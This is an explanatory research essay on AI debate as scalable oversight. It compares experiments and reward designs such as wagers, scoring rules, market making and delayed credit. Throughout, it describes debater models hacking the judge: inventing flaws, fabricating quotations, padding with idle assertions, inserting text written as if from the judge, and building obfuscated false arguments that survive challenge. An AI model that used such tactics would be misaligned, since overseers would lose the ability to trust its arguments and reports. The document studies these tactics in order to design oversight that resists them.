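The MATS results come from a single random seed, so chance could account for some of the differences between formats. The team said their other experiments were consistent with these results, but they had spent more effort improving the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. With a stronger judge, Qwen3-30B, the methods gave similar accuracy. This judge also came to reject more correct solutions, but more gradually than the weaker judge did.

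Kenton and colleagues emphasise that the MATS debaters were already good at the problems before training, which left less to learn. They think this is why the team limited the debaters' output to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. That was still far looser than a 150-word limit, which may help explain why the critic overwhelmed the judge. The two experiments also had different judges and speaking orders, so comparing them can't show how much the word limit mattered.

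### Do rebuttals help?

Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates and found no sign that giving Alice a chance to answer false objections had helped. In the three pairings of models where debate had helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. The critic's opening speech accounted for the whole benefit, mainly by making the judge less likely to accept wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues didn't train their debaters, and they caution that rebuttals might still be valuable in training.

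Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found in 2026 that longer debates made judge hacking less likely. Its researchers used a cheaper substitute for training called best-of-n sampling, which generates n solutions and keeps the one the judge likes most. If a pool contains N solutions and the judge ranks one of them r places from the bottom, the chance of choosing it is

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

With 50 solutions in the pool, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. Increasing n therefore imitates the effect of training a model towards what the judge prefers. The researchers also generated 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took more than 50,000 responses per question.

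On programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge preferred lowered accuracy. Adding a critique prevented this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. But on formal proofs written in the language Lean, rebuttals made the judge accept more solutions and lowered accuracy, so some of them probably defended bad proofs successfully.

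Some of the benefit might have come from the extra computation rather than the debate. Arcadia Alignment tested this by letting the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal contained. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but not on the proofs. This test controls for extra thinking but not for padding, because the researchers didn't give the judge useless extra text.

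One of the programming examples suggests that the judge didn't always check what it read. The problem involves a random walk, and the simplest relevant case has three points in a row. A walker starts in the middle and keeps moving to a random neighbour until it has visited all three. The first move reaches one end, and crossing to the other takes four more moves on average, so the answer is 5. The proposed formula gives 6. In one critique, the critic also got 6 and found no fault with the formula in this case, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. In another, the critic wrongly gave the answer as 4 and declared the formula refuted, which brought the judge's estimate down to about 0.

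Irrelevant objections could also harm the critic. The critics in this experiment had no private reasoning, so they sometimes described several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. According to Arcadia Alignment, the judge was then suspicious of the real flaw too. As in the dilution effect, weak points made a strong one less persuasive, although here the judge also had a good reason to trust the critic less.

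The results for rebuttals come from quite different debates:

| Experiment | Last to speak | Judge | Effect of rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | Both sides at once | Usually checked the critic's claims where debate helped | No measurable change |
| Kenton and colleagues, standard judge | Alice | Reasoned step by step | No advantage in preliminary runs |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | Alice | No private reasoning and short replies | More reliable verdicts and more accurate solutions |
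| Arcadia Alignment | Proposer | Answered yes or no without reasoning | Helped on programming and puzzles, hurt on proofs |

Rebuttals seem most useful to judges who can't check a critique on their own. With the weakened judge, adding a rebuttal raised Alice's accuracy almost to its level with the standard judge and no rebuttal. But this can't be the full explanation, because the benefits of the extra rounds largely remained when Arcadia Alignment let its judge reason before answering on the programming problems.

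Whether the critic is free to agree may matter too. Elasky and colleagues let their critics agree, and the critics' mistakes were mostly endorsements of wrong solutions, so rebuttals had few invented flaws to correct. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critics to concede, and Bob stopped conceding during training. When a critic attacks every solution, many of its objections to correct ones will be spurious, which gives a rebuttal more to correct.

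Extra rounds also change who speaks last. Carro and colleagues found that their judge favoured the second debater when the debaters took turns. A final rebuttal gives this advantage to the proposer, while the longer MATS format gave it to the critic. These experiments don't separate the value of answering an objection from the advantage of having the last word, so they don't establish whether rebuttals help.

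The experiments also disagree about whether training the critic helps. Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from choosing stronger critiques over ordinary ones, but in preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that critics that didn't learn were no better than having no critic. The difference may arise because Alice can learn during training what a fixed critic misses, whereas best-of-n sampling only selects from solutions she could already write. Arcadia Alignment also used only 28 questions in its main experiment, too few to detect a small benefit.

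### Resolving disagreements together

Developers could ask the two models to cooperate instead of making the debate longer. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which each model looks for the crux, the premise or step that explains why they disagree. Each model then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a judge gives the final answer. Looking for the crux is a kind of relevance rule because it directs both models to the source of their disagreement.

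They used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was initially right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker than the models advising them:

| Help given to the judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate between fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Independent advice from both models | 57.0% |
| Collaborative disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

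Debate gave these judges almost no help in deciding which model to believe, since a coin toss would have been right half the time. But this was debate without any training, and each model had to defend its first answer even if the other's arguments would otherwise have led it to switch. Judges also did better on average with independent advice than with debate, so the exchange itself may have confused them.

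The better result for collaboration provides little evidence about how judges assess arguments, because GPT-4o-mini, the judge, was mostly approving decisions the models had already made. The two models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer at least 99.5% of the time. Following the more accurate model in each pair would have given the right answer 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the collaborative procedure, although a judge wouldn't necessarily know which model that was.

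The models could also agree on a wrong answer, which the judge would then accept. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honestly trying to find the truth, and say that their procedure is as vulnerable as debate if one isn't. Stronger judges did about three percentage points better with debate than with the collaborative version. In the collaborative version, the models had a different aim, could switch sides and were told to look for the crux, so the comparison can't show which of these changes helped.

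### Has anyone tested the relevance standard by itself?

No published experiment seems to have kept the debates the same and changed only the judge's relevance standard. In the closest test, Elasky and colleagues reran one pairing of models on programming problems with a simpler judge prompt. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 percentage points to 7.3, because the judge did better with consultancy while its results with debate hardly changed. They were testing how much the result depended on the prompt, not comparing relevance standards. But if rewording a prompt can nearly halve the measured benefit of debate, a relevance instruction might also have a large effect.

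Other experiments changed the instructions for the wrong participant or changed several things at once. Kenton and colleagues gave Bob two sets of instructions, but in every debate they told the judge to ignore persuasive language and consider only Alice's final answer. They also warned the debate judge, but not the judge working alone, to examine Bob's critique carefully, so their comparison of the two includes the effect of that warning. A fair test would show the same judge the same transcripts under different relevance rules. It would then train debaters under each rule, because a rule that works on existing arguments may fail once debaters learn to exploit it.

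Separating the harm done by irrelevant truths from the harm done by lies would also require someone to label the individual assertions, because the training experiments record whether the judge's verdict was right, not which statements influenced it. A rule against false statements would deal with the invented arithmetic errors in the DeepMind debates. But many of Bob's complaints about ambiguous wording may have been true but irrelevant, and only a relevance standard would deal with those.

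The training experiments also used mathematics problems, where the researchers could look up the answer and check whether an objection had affected it. On a question such as whether a research plan is promising, a critic can always find another consideration that has some bearing on the answer, and there may be no correct answer to help determine whether that consideration is spurious. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find sound reasoning harder to recognise on such questions, but they haven't yet trained debaters on them.

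## Rewarding useful indirect claims but not padding

Even if a judge can tell which assertions are relevant, debaters will learn to make relevant assertions only if the reward depends on relevance. Suppose Alice reports that a difficult step in her solution passed a test. The report has a likelihood ratio of about 2.8 for her final answer, but only because it suggests that the step is valid. A good reward would give her a reason to include the report without giving her a reason to surround it with filler.

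Researchers have trained debaters with some of the designs below and only suggested others. The hypothetical ones are simple constructions for comparison.

| Design | What a debater earns | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | A share of the judge's votes | Tried in training |
| Length cap | The same, minus a penalty for extra words | Tried in training |
| Price per assertion | The shift in the judge's odds, minus a fixed charge for each assertion | Hypothetical |
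| Recursion payments | The score for the debate, minus a charge for choosing the next topic | Developed for debates between people |
| Wagers | Winnings from bets on what the judge would conclude | Proposed |
| Penalty for spurious critiques | The verdict, minus a large penalty if the opponent exposes an objection | Proposed |
| Simultaneous final statements | The verdict, with neither side speaking last | Proposed for trained critics; people and models have debated in simultaneous turns |
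| Judge's confidence | More, the surer the judge is that the debater is right | Tried in training |
| Scoring rule | Movement towards a known answer | A similar reward tried in training |
| Market making | Movement in a forecast of the judge's final view | Proposed, then applied to language models |
| Removal | The difference it makes to leave an assertion out | Hypothetical |
| Delayed credit | Nothing until the link survives a challenge | Hypothetical |

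### Paying only for the verdict

When Alice's reward is her share of the judge's votes, any sentence that increases her share increases her reward equally, whether it is an indirect claim or filler. If there are eight votes, filler that gains her one more vote adds 0.125 to her reward. The reward applies to her whole response, so training can identify which sentences helped only by comparing many responses.

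An opponent can discourage some filler without any special rule. When Alice trained without a critic, comments written as if from the judge or Bob took over her solutions. These comments were absent from the late debates that Kenton and colleagues examined. The word limit can't directly explain their absence, because it never applied to her solutions. Alice still skipped steps, though, and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

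Averaging the votes also rewards objections that wouldn't change the verdict. Bob learned to complain about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These complaints sometimes won him a few votes but rarely a majority. If he wins two of eight votes, he earns 0.25, whereas a majority rule would give him nothing. But a majority rule would also give him nothing for a sound objection that won three votes, so he would have less reason to improve it.

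Kenton and colleagues narrow down which turn deserves the reward. They pick a turn at random, generate several alternatives to it from the same transcript, and continue each one to a verdict. They train only on these alternatives. Everything before that turn is identical, so a difference in reward must come from the turn itself or what followed it. This method doesn't separate the assertions within a turn, so if Alice puts one good indirect claim among three idle remarks, all four get the same reward.

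### Length caps

A length cap discourages filler when Bob needs the space for a real objection. If he has no real objection, he loses nothing by filling the space with idle ones. The cap also restricts indirect claims more than direct ones, because Bob has to explain the link as well as state the claim. In a post about the experiments, Kenton and colleagues suggest that a different protocol, or rules in the judge's prompt, might instead help prevent judge hacking.

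### A price for each assertion

A developer could instead apply a penalty for each assertion. Suppose, for example, that a debater's reward for an assertion is the natural logarithm of the factor by which it shifts the judge's odds in their favour. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the developer can subtract the penalty from each assertion's reward.

The judge starts with even odds, and Alice reports her test, which has a likelihood ratio of 2.8 in her favour. Bob replies with ten idle assertions. Each has a true likelihood ratio of 1, but the judge misreads it as 1.15 in Bob's favour. Together the misreadings multiply to 1.15¹⁰, or about 4.0, which outweighs Alice's 2.8. The judge now thinks Alice has a 41% chance of being right, when the evidence supports 74%.

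With a price of 0.2 per assertion, and Alice's link counted as a second assertion, the rewards are:

| | Ratio as the judge sees it | Natural logarithm | Price | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One idle assertion | 1.15 | 0.14 | 0.2 | −0.06 |
| Ten idle assertions | 4.0 | 1.40 | 2.0 | −0.60 |
| The test result and its link | 2.8 | 1.05 | 0.4 | +0.65 |

Bob now loses by padding, while Alice still gains from her indirect claim. Any penalty between 0.14 and 0.52 would have this effect here, but a developer wouldn't know the range in advance. If Bob found filler that the judge misread as having a ratio of 1.3, each piece would earn him 0.26, so a penalty of 0.2 wouldn't stop him. The penalty also helps the judge only once debaters have learned to leave filler out, since it does nothing about filler the judge has already read.

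Debaters could avoid the penalty by packing several assertions into one sentence. Someone would have to decide what counts as a single assertion, or the developer would have to base the penalty on word count, which would penalize explanation as a cap does.

The penalty also discourages honest arguments made of many small steps. Suppose Alice has ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a true ratio of 1.15. Together they are worth more than the test, but including each one still loses her 0.06, so she would learn to leave them all out. The penalty depends on how far the judge moves, so it is the same for a small amount of real evidence as for a misreading that moves the judge equally far.

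Long proofs have a similar problem. A debater who moves the judge from even odds to 99% earns ln 99, or about 4.6, which is enough to offset the penalty for 22 assertions. The partial arguments for correct answers that Barnes and Christiano published had around 30 claims each, which would bring a penalty of 6.0. The penalty would also apply to the useful extra reasons that make an argument stable.

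### Charging for disputes

Recursion payments partly avoid this drawback because they apply when a debater chooses the next topic, not when a debater makes an assertion. A long honest argument requires little payment if the opponent accepts most of it, but filler also requires no payment if nobody disputes it.

*Of arguments and wagers* (paulfchristiano, 2020), which Paul Christiano wrote in 2014, proposes that debaters bet on whether the judge would accept a claim after hearing the arguments. Their confidence determines how many points the judge can keep as compensation for listening. Suppose Alice and Bob both think they have more than a two-thirds chance of winning. Each is willing to risk two points to win one, so the judge can accept both bets, collect two points from the loser, give one to the winner and keep one. If one point isn't enough, the judge raises the stakes until either the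 profit is large enough or the debaters nearly agree on the odds. If they nearly agree, the judge uses those odds without hearing the dispute.

Debaters bet points that represent the judge's attention, and a debater who runs out can't make any more claims. Debaters can also bet on intermediate claims. The judge decides which of two competing claims would be a more helpful summary within the original argument, so a debater can answer a true but unhelpful claim by saying that the judge should ignore it. A useful indirect claim uses almost no points if both sides agree about it.

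The bets are still about what the judge will believe, so if both debaters know that the judge is persuaded by a certain kind of filler, the odds will reflect that. Luck can also decide the debate if the stakes are too high. Christiano suggests that with N similar claims, each stake should be at most 1/√N of the total points, which is a tenth for 100 claims. A debater may also accept a slightly bad bet to influence the main verdict, so betting wouldn't eliminate padding.

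### Penalizing spurious critiques

The researchers at MATS saw their critic learn to condemn every solution. They then suggested penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. This would discourage invented flaws, but it could also discourage sound objections that are hard to explain.

Suppose a successful objection adds 0.5 to Bob's score and one the judge labels spurious subtracts 2. He breaks even when the chance of that label is 20%. If the judge labels invented flaws spurious half the time, Bob loses 0.75 on average by raising one. But if the judge also mislabels sound objections as spurious 30% of the time, he loses 0.25 on average by raising one of those. The judge is more likely to misunderstand an objection that depends on several intermediate claims, so Bob may learn not to raise it.

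If spurious critiques were penalized, Alice would gain by calling every critique spurious, and Bob could respond with objections too vague to disprove. It would be safer to penalize mistakes that a program can check. Kenton and colleagues found that, with the weakened judge, Bob routinely made up direct quotations. A program could catch these by comparing them with Alice's solution, but it couldn't tell whether an accurate quotation was relevant.

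Bob also needs an alternative to attacking, since agreeing with a correct solution earns him very little. A developer might offer an intermediate reward for a draw, but in preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, and possibly worse.

The MATS researchers also suggested simultaneous final statements, so that the critic would not get the last word. But both sides could still save new material for the end, where neither could answer it, so the rules would have to ban new claims and links in final statements. Simultaneous statements also do not prevent padding, since both sides can pad theirs.

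### Why scoring rules need a known answer

A scoring rule rewards a forecast after someone has found out what happened. A rule is proper if forecasters maximize their average score by reporting the probability they actually believe. For example, the logarithmic rule gives a score of ln x if the event happens and ln(1 − x) if it doesn't, where x is the reported probability. Someone who believes the probability is p expects a score of

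p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x),

which is highest when x = p.

Barnes and Christiano used a proper scoring rule for debaters who state probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98%, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever assigned more probability to what turned out to be true, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under the logarithmic rule, the dishonest debater scores 0.02 higher than the honest one when the claim is true and 5.3 lower when it is false. On average, exaggerating lowers the score by about 0.09.

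The same rule can reward assertions. If an assertion moves the judge's probability that Alice is right from q to q′, its payment is

ln(q′/q) if she is right, and
ln[(1 − q′)/(1 − q)] if she is wrong.

Alice's test result moves the probability from 50% to 74%. The reward for this is 0.39 if her answer is right and −0.65 if it is wrong. The average reward over all possible test results is about 0.12, which is the 0.17 bits of mutual information from the earlier calculation converted to natural-log units.

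Alice would lose money on average by padding, even if assertions had no price. Suppose she made ten idle assertions and the judge misread them in her favour, so that the judge's probability rose from 50% to 80%. She would gain 0.47 if she was right and lose 0.93 if she was wrong. If she was right half the time, and padded equally often whether she was right or wrong, she would lose 0.23 on average. Splitting an argument into pieces wouldn't help her either, because the payments always add up to the difference between the judge's final and initial scores.

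This only works if the answer is known, because otherwise nobody can tell which of the two payments applies. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, show what can go wrong when payment depends on the recipient's reaction instead. A forecaster gives an event a 10% chance. A seller of information knows two facts. The first fact alone would raise the forecast to 40%, but the second adds context, and someone who knew both would say 20%.

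A seller who earns more when the information seems more valuable to the forecaster has an incentive to leave out the context. The paper measures the benefit as ln 0.4 − ln 0.1 without the context and ln 0.2 − ln 0.1 with it, but the forecaster gains those amounts only if the event happens. The expected gain over both outcomes, using the forecaster's new probability in each case, is 0.31 without the context and 0.04 with it, so the incentive remains.

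The true value is negative. Given both facts, the event has a 20% chance of happening, and a forecast of 40% scores 0.05 worse on average than the original 10%. Telling the forecaster both facts improves the score by 0.04. Paying the seller based on the outcome would therefore reward including the context, but paying based on the forecaster's reaction rewards misleading the forecaster. In AI debate, the second kind of payment would encourage Alice to mention the slow passport service and leave out the expedited one.

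Developers could use a scoring rule on questions they can already answer, and hope that debaters keep the same habits on other questions. In the closest experiment so far, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and the critic improved only slowly. A developer who knew the answers could also reward Alice for correct answers directly, so the scoring rule would be worth the extra effort only if good arguing transferred to harder questions.

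### Paying for the judge's confidence

When the correct answer is unknown, the judge's confidence can still determine each debater's reward. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about research at New York University and Anthropic, describes a design in which a judge who is 75% confident in one side gives that debater a small reward and the other a small penalty. Debaters must support factual claims with evidence, and the judge can stay at 50–50 if neither side makes a satisfactory case. A debater who offers only filler should then earn nothing, provided the judge recognises it as filler.

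Rewarding Alice for every rise in the judge's confidence and penalizing her for every fall would give her the same total as a single reward at the end. She couldn't earn more by splitting up her evidence, but she would still benefit from any misconceptions the judge held at the end.

In early experiments with Claude 2, a 2023 model, each debater wrote one long argument without seeing the other's. Training raised the debaters' persuasiveness rating by 100 Elo points, so a trained debater would beat an untrained one about 64% of the time. The judge also became more accurate. However, the researchers had also trained the judge on correct answers, so this doesn't show that confidence is a safe reward when the judge is fixed.

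### Market making

In *AI safety via market making*, Evan Hubinger proposes rewarding changes in a forecast of the judge's final view, not in the judge's current view. For a yes-or-no question, the procedure is:

1. A predictor forecasts the probability that the judge will give to "yes" after hearing all the arguments.
2. An adversary makes an argument designed to change that forecast as much as possible, in either direction.
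3. The predictor makes a new forecast, and the adversary earns more the further it has moved.
4. They repeat this until the forecast settles or they reach a limit.
5. The judge reads the arguments and gives a final probability, and the predictor earns more the closer its forecasts were.

After training, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the adversary. The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. A trader who could change the event's probability would buy shares first and profit when the price moved. If the price stays stable even though traders can do this, no available argument should move it much.

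The forecast should reduce the reward for easily corrected claims. In the example with the two facts, a predictor who expected the context to come up later would move from 10% to 20% rather than to 40%. The forecast could also reward an indirect claim before anyone states the link, if the predictor expects the link to eventually convince the judge. But it would still reward padding that would sway the judge even after every counterargument. A reader of the proposal pointed out that a judge who has stopped changing their mind isn't necessarily right.

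An adversary who is rewarded for moving the judge's estimate in either direction can also benefit from releasing information slowly. In another example from the discussion, a judge estimates how many of 100 coins landed heads by counting the known heads and assuming that half of the unseen coins are heads. Each coin the adversary reveals moves the estimate up or down by half a head, so revealing them one by one produces a total movement of 50, however they landed. If exactly 50 are heads, revealing them all at once would produce no movement.

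Hubinger therefore wants the adversary to be myopic, meaning it optimizes only its reward for the current step. It should then present at once everything that supports its current direction. In the coin example, it could still reveal all the heads in one step and all the tails in the next, moving the estimate up by 25 and then back down. The predictor would have to learn to expect the tails.

Myopia creates a problem for assertions that matter only together, such as the positions of the two switches controlling the staircase lamp. A myopic adversary would reveal both positions if they fitted in a single turn, which would also put the claim and its link together. But it has no reason to reveal one position now so that the other will be useful later, so it might never start an argument that needed several turns. A debater who cares about the whole debate doesn't have this problem, but can gain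 reward by splitting up evidence when reward depends on movement in either direction.

Long arguments are also harder in market making because no opponent narrows the dispute. Suppose the judge has to add 100 numbers but can add only two at a time. In a debate, Bob can dispute Alice's total for one half of the list, then for half of that, and so on. After about seven rounds, they reach a sum the judge can check. In market making, the judge has no reason to trust the adversary's total for half the list and may have to do all 99 additions. Hubinger suggested letting the adversary cite the predictor's forecasts for the two halves. This works if the forecasts for shorter lists are already right, but many questions have no obvious shorter version.

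Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend market making beyond yes-or-no forecasts and describe their mechanism as imperfect. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to systems of several language models and suggests using agents that have no access to past information to prevent long-term manipulation.

### Removing an assertion and judging again

Another way to measure an assertion's contribution is to delete it, ask the judge for a new verdict, and set its credit to the difference between the two verdicts. If Alice's test result convinced the judge, removing it should lower the judge's confidence in her answer, so she would receive credit even though the result supported her answer only indirectly.

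This works poorly when assertions depend on one another. If the judge has seen two fingerprints on the gun, removing either one changes almost nothing, because the other still proves that the defendant handled the gun. Each would receive almost no credit, although removing both would greatly weaken the case. The lamp example has the opposite problem, because removing the position of either switch takes the judge from certainty back to 50%, so each would receive full credit for a conclusion that needed both.

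A fairer measure is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages an assertion's effect over every order in which the judge could have heard the assertions. The two fingerprints would share the credit equally, and so would the two switches. But with ten assertions, the judge might have to assess 1,024 versions of the transcript, compared with 11 for removing them one at a time. A developer could reduce the work by sampling a few orders at random, though this would make the reward noisier.

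Removing a statement also leaves any replies to it without context. Alice could exploit this by making her good arguments refer back to her filler, so that removing the filler makes them hard to follow. Even without such tricks, removal measures only how the judge reacts, so if the judge misreads an idle assertion as having a ratio of 1.15, removing it will show that it had that effect.

### Delayed credit

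Delayed credit combines several of these ideas. A debater can make an indirect claim at any time but earns nothing for it until the claim and its link have survived a challenge:

1. Alice makes an assertion and pays a small price for it.
2. She states the link, also for a small price, while Bob still has a turn in which to reply.
3. Bob can dispute the assertion, dispute the link or accept both.
4. If both survive, the judge compares the case with and without the whole chain, and Alice earns credit for the difference.
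5. If she never states a link, or the link fails, she earns nothing and doesn't get her payments back.

Waiting costs nothing in training, because the developer normally calculates rewards after the debate ends. And since idle assertions should no longer earn anything, the price can be much lower. The next table compares a price of 0.05 with the earlier one, assuming that the judge rejects bad links and accepts good ones. With delayed credit, each of the ten idle or small assertions comes with its own link:

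| | Immediate credit, price 0.2 | Delayed credit, price 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten idle assertions | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| The test result and its link | +0.65 | +0.95 |
| Ten small pieces of real evidence | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| An honest argument with 30 claims that moves the judge from 50% to 99% | −1.4 | +3.1 |

The last two rows show the main advantage, which is that honest arguments made of small steps become worthwhile again. The judge doesn't have to be perfect to deter padding. An idle assertion and its link carry a penalty of 0.10 and would earn 0.14 if the judge accepted them, so padding lowers the debater's expected reward if the judge rejects more than 28% of bad links. But if the debater learns in training to produce filler that the judge misreads as having a ratio of 2, the judge would have to reject more than 86% of those links.

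This design handles the lamp example easily. Alice reports the position of the top switch and receives no credit yet. She then reports the position of the bottom switch and explains how the two together determine whether the lamp is on. If Bob can't refute this, she receives credit for the whole chain, and nobody has to divide it between the switches. If Bob had revealed the bottom switch's position instead, Alice could still complete the chain by explaining how the two switches together determine whether the lamp is on.

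The judge should also keep any evidence that comes up while the debaters argue about a link. In an example from Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, someone must choose between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. They learn that legumes are toxic, then that boiling removes the toxins. If they use the fact about boiling only to assess how useful the toxicity warning is, and then forget it, they will choose rice when boiled legumes would have been better. In a debate, the reason a link fails may be the best evidence about the main question.

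Delayed credit alone doesn't prevent evasion. If Bob praises Bali's beaches instead of answering the passport objection, his link may be sound, because beaches are a reason to visit. The judge could withhold credit for the beaches until Bob answers or concedes the objection. Bob could also stall by challenging every link Alice offers, so challenges would need to carry a penalty too. But if the penalty is too high, bad links will go unchallenged and earn credit.

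This design fails against obfuscated arguments. In the example from formal logic, every link is valid and Bob can only guess where the false claim is. After ten rounds, Alice has made only 20 claims along the path the debate followed, for a total penalty of 1.0. If the judge becomes 99% confident in her false conclusion, she earns 4.6. A false argument like hers would survive every challenge 99.9% of the time, and a sound one would always survive, so survival is almost no evidence of soundness.

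The judge could base the credit on how likely Bob was to find a flaw if one existed. Alice's obfuscated argument would then earn almost nothing, but so would an honest argument of the same length that was at least as hard for Bob to check. The judge would also need to know how good Bob is at finding flaws, and Bob would benefit from appearing worse at it than he is.
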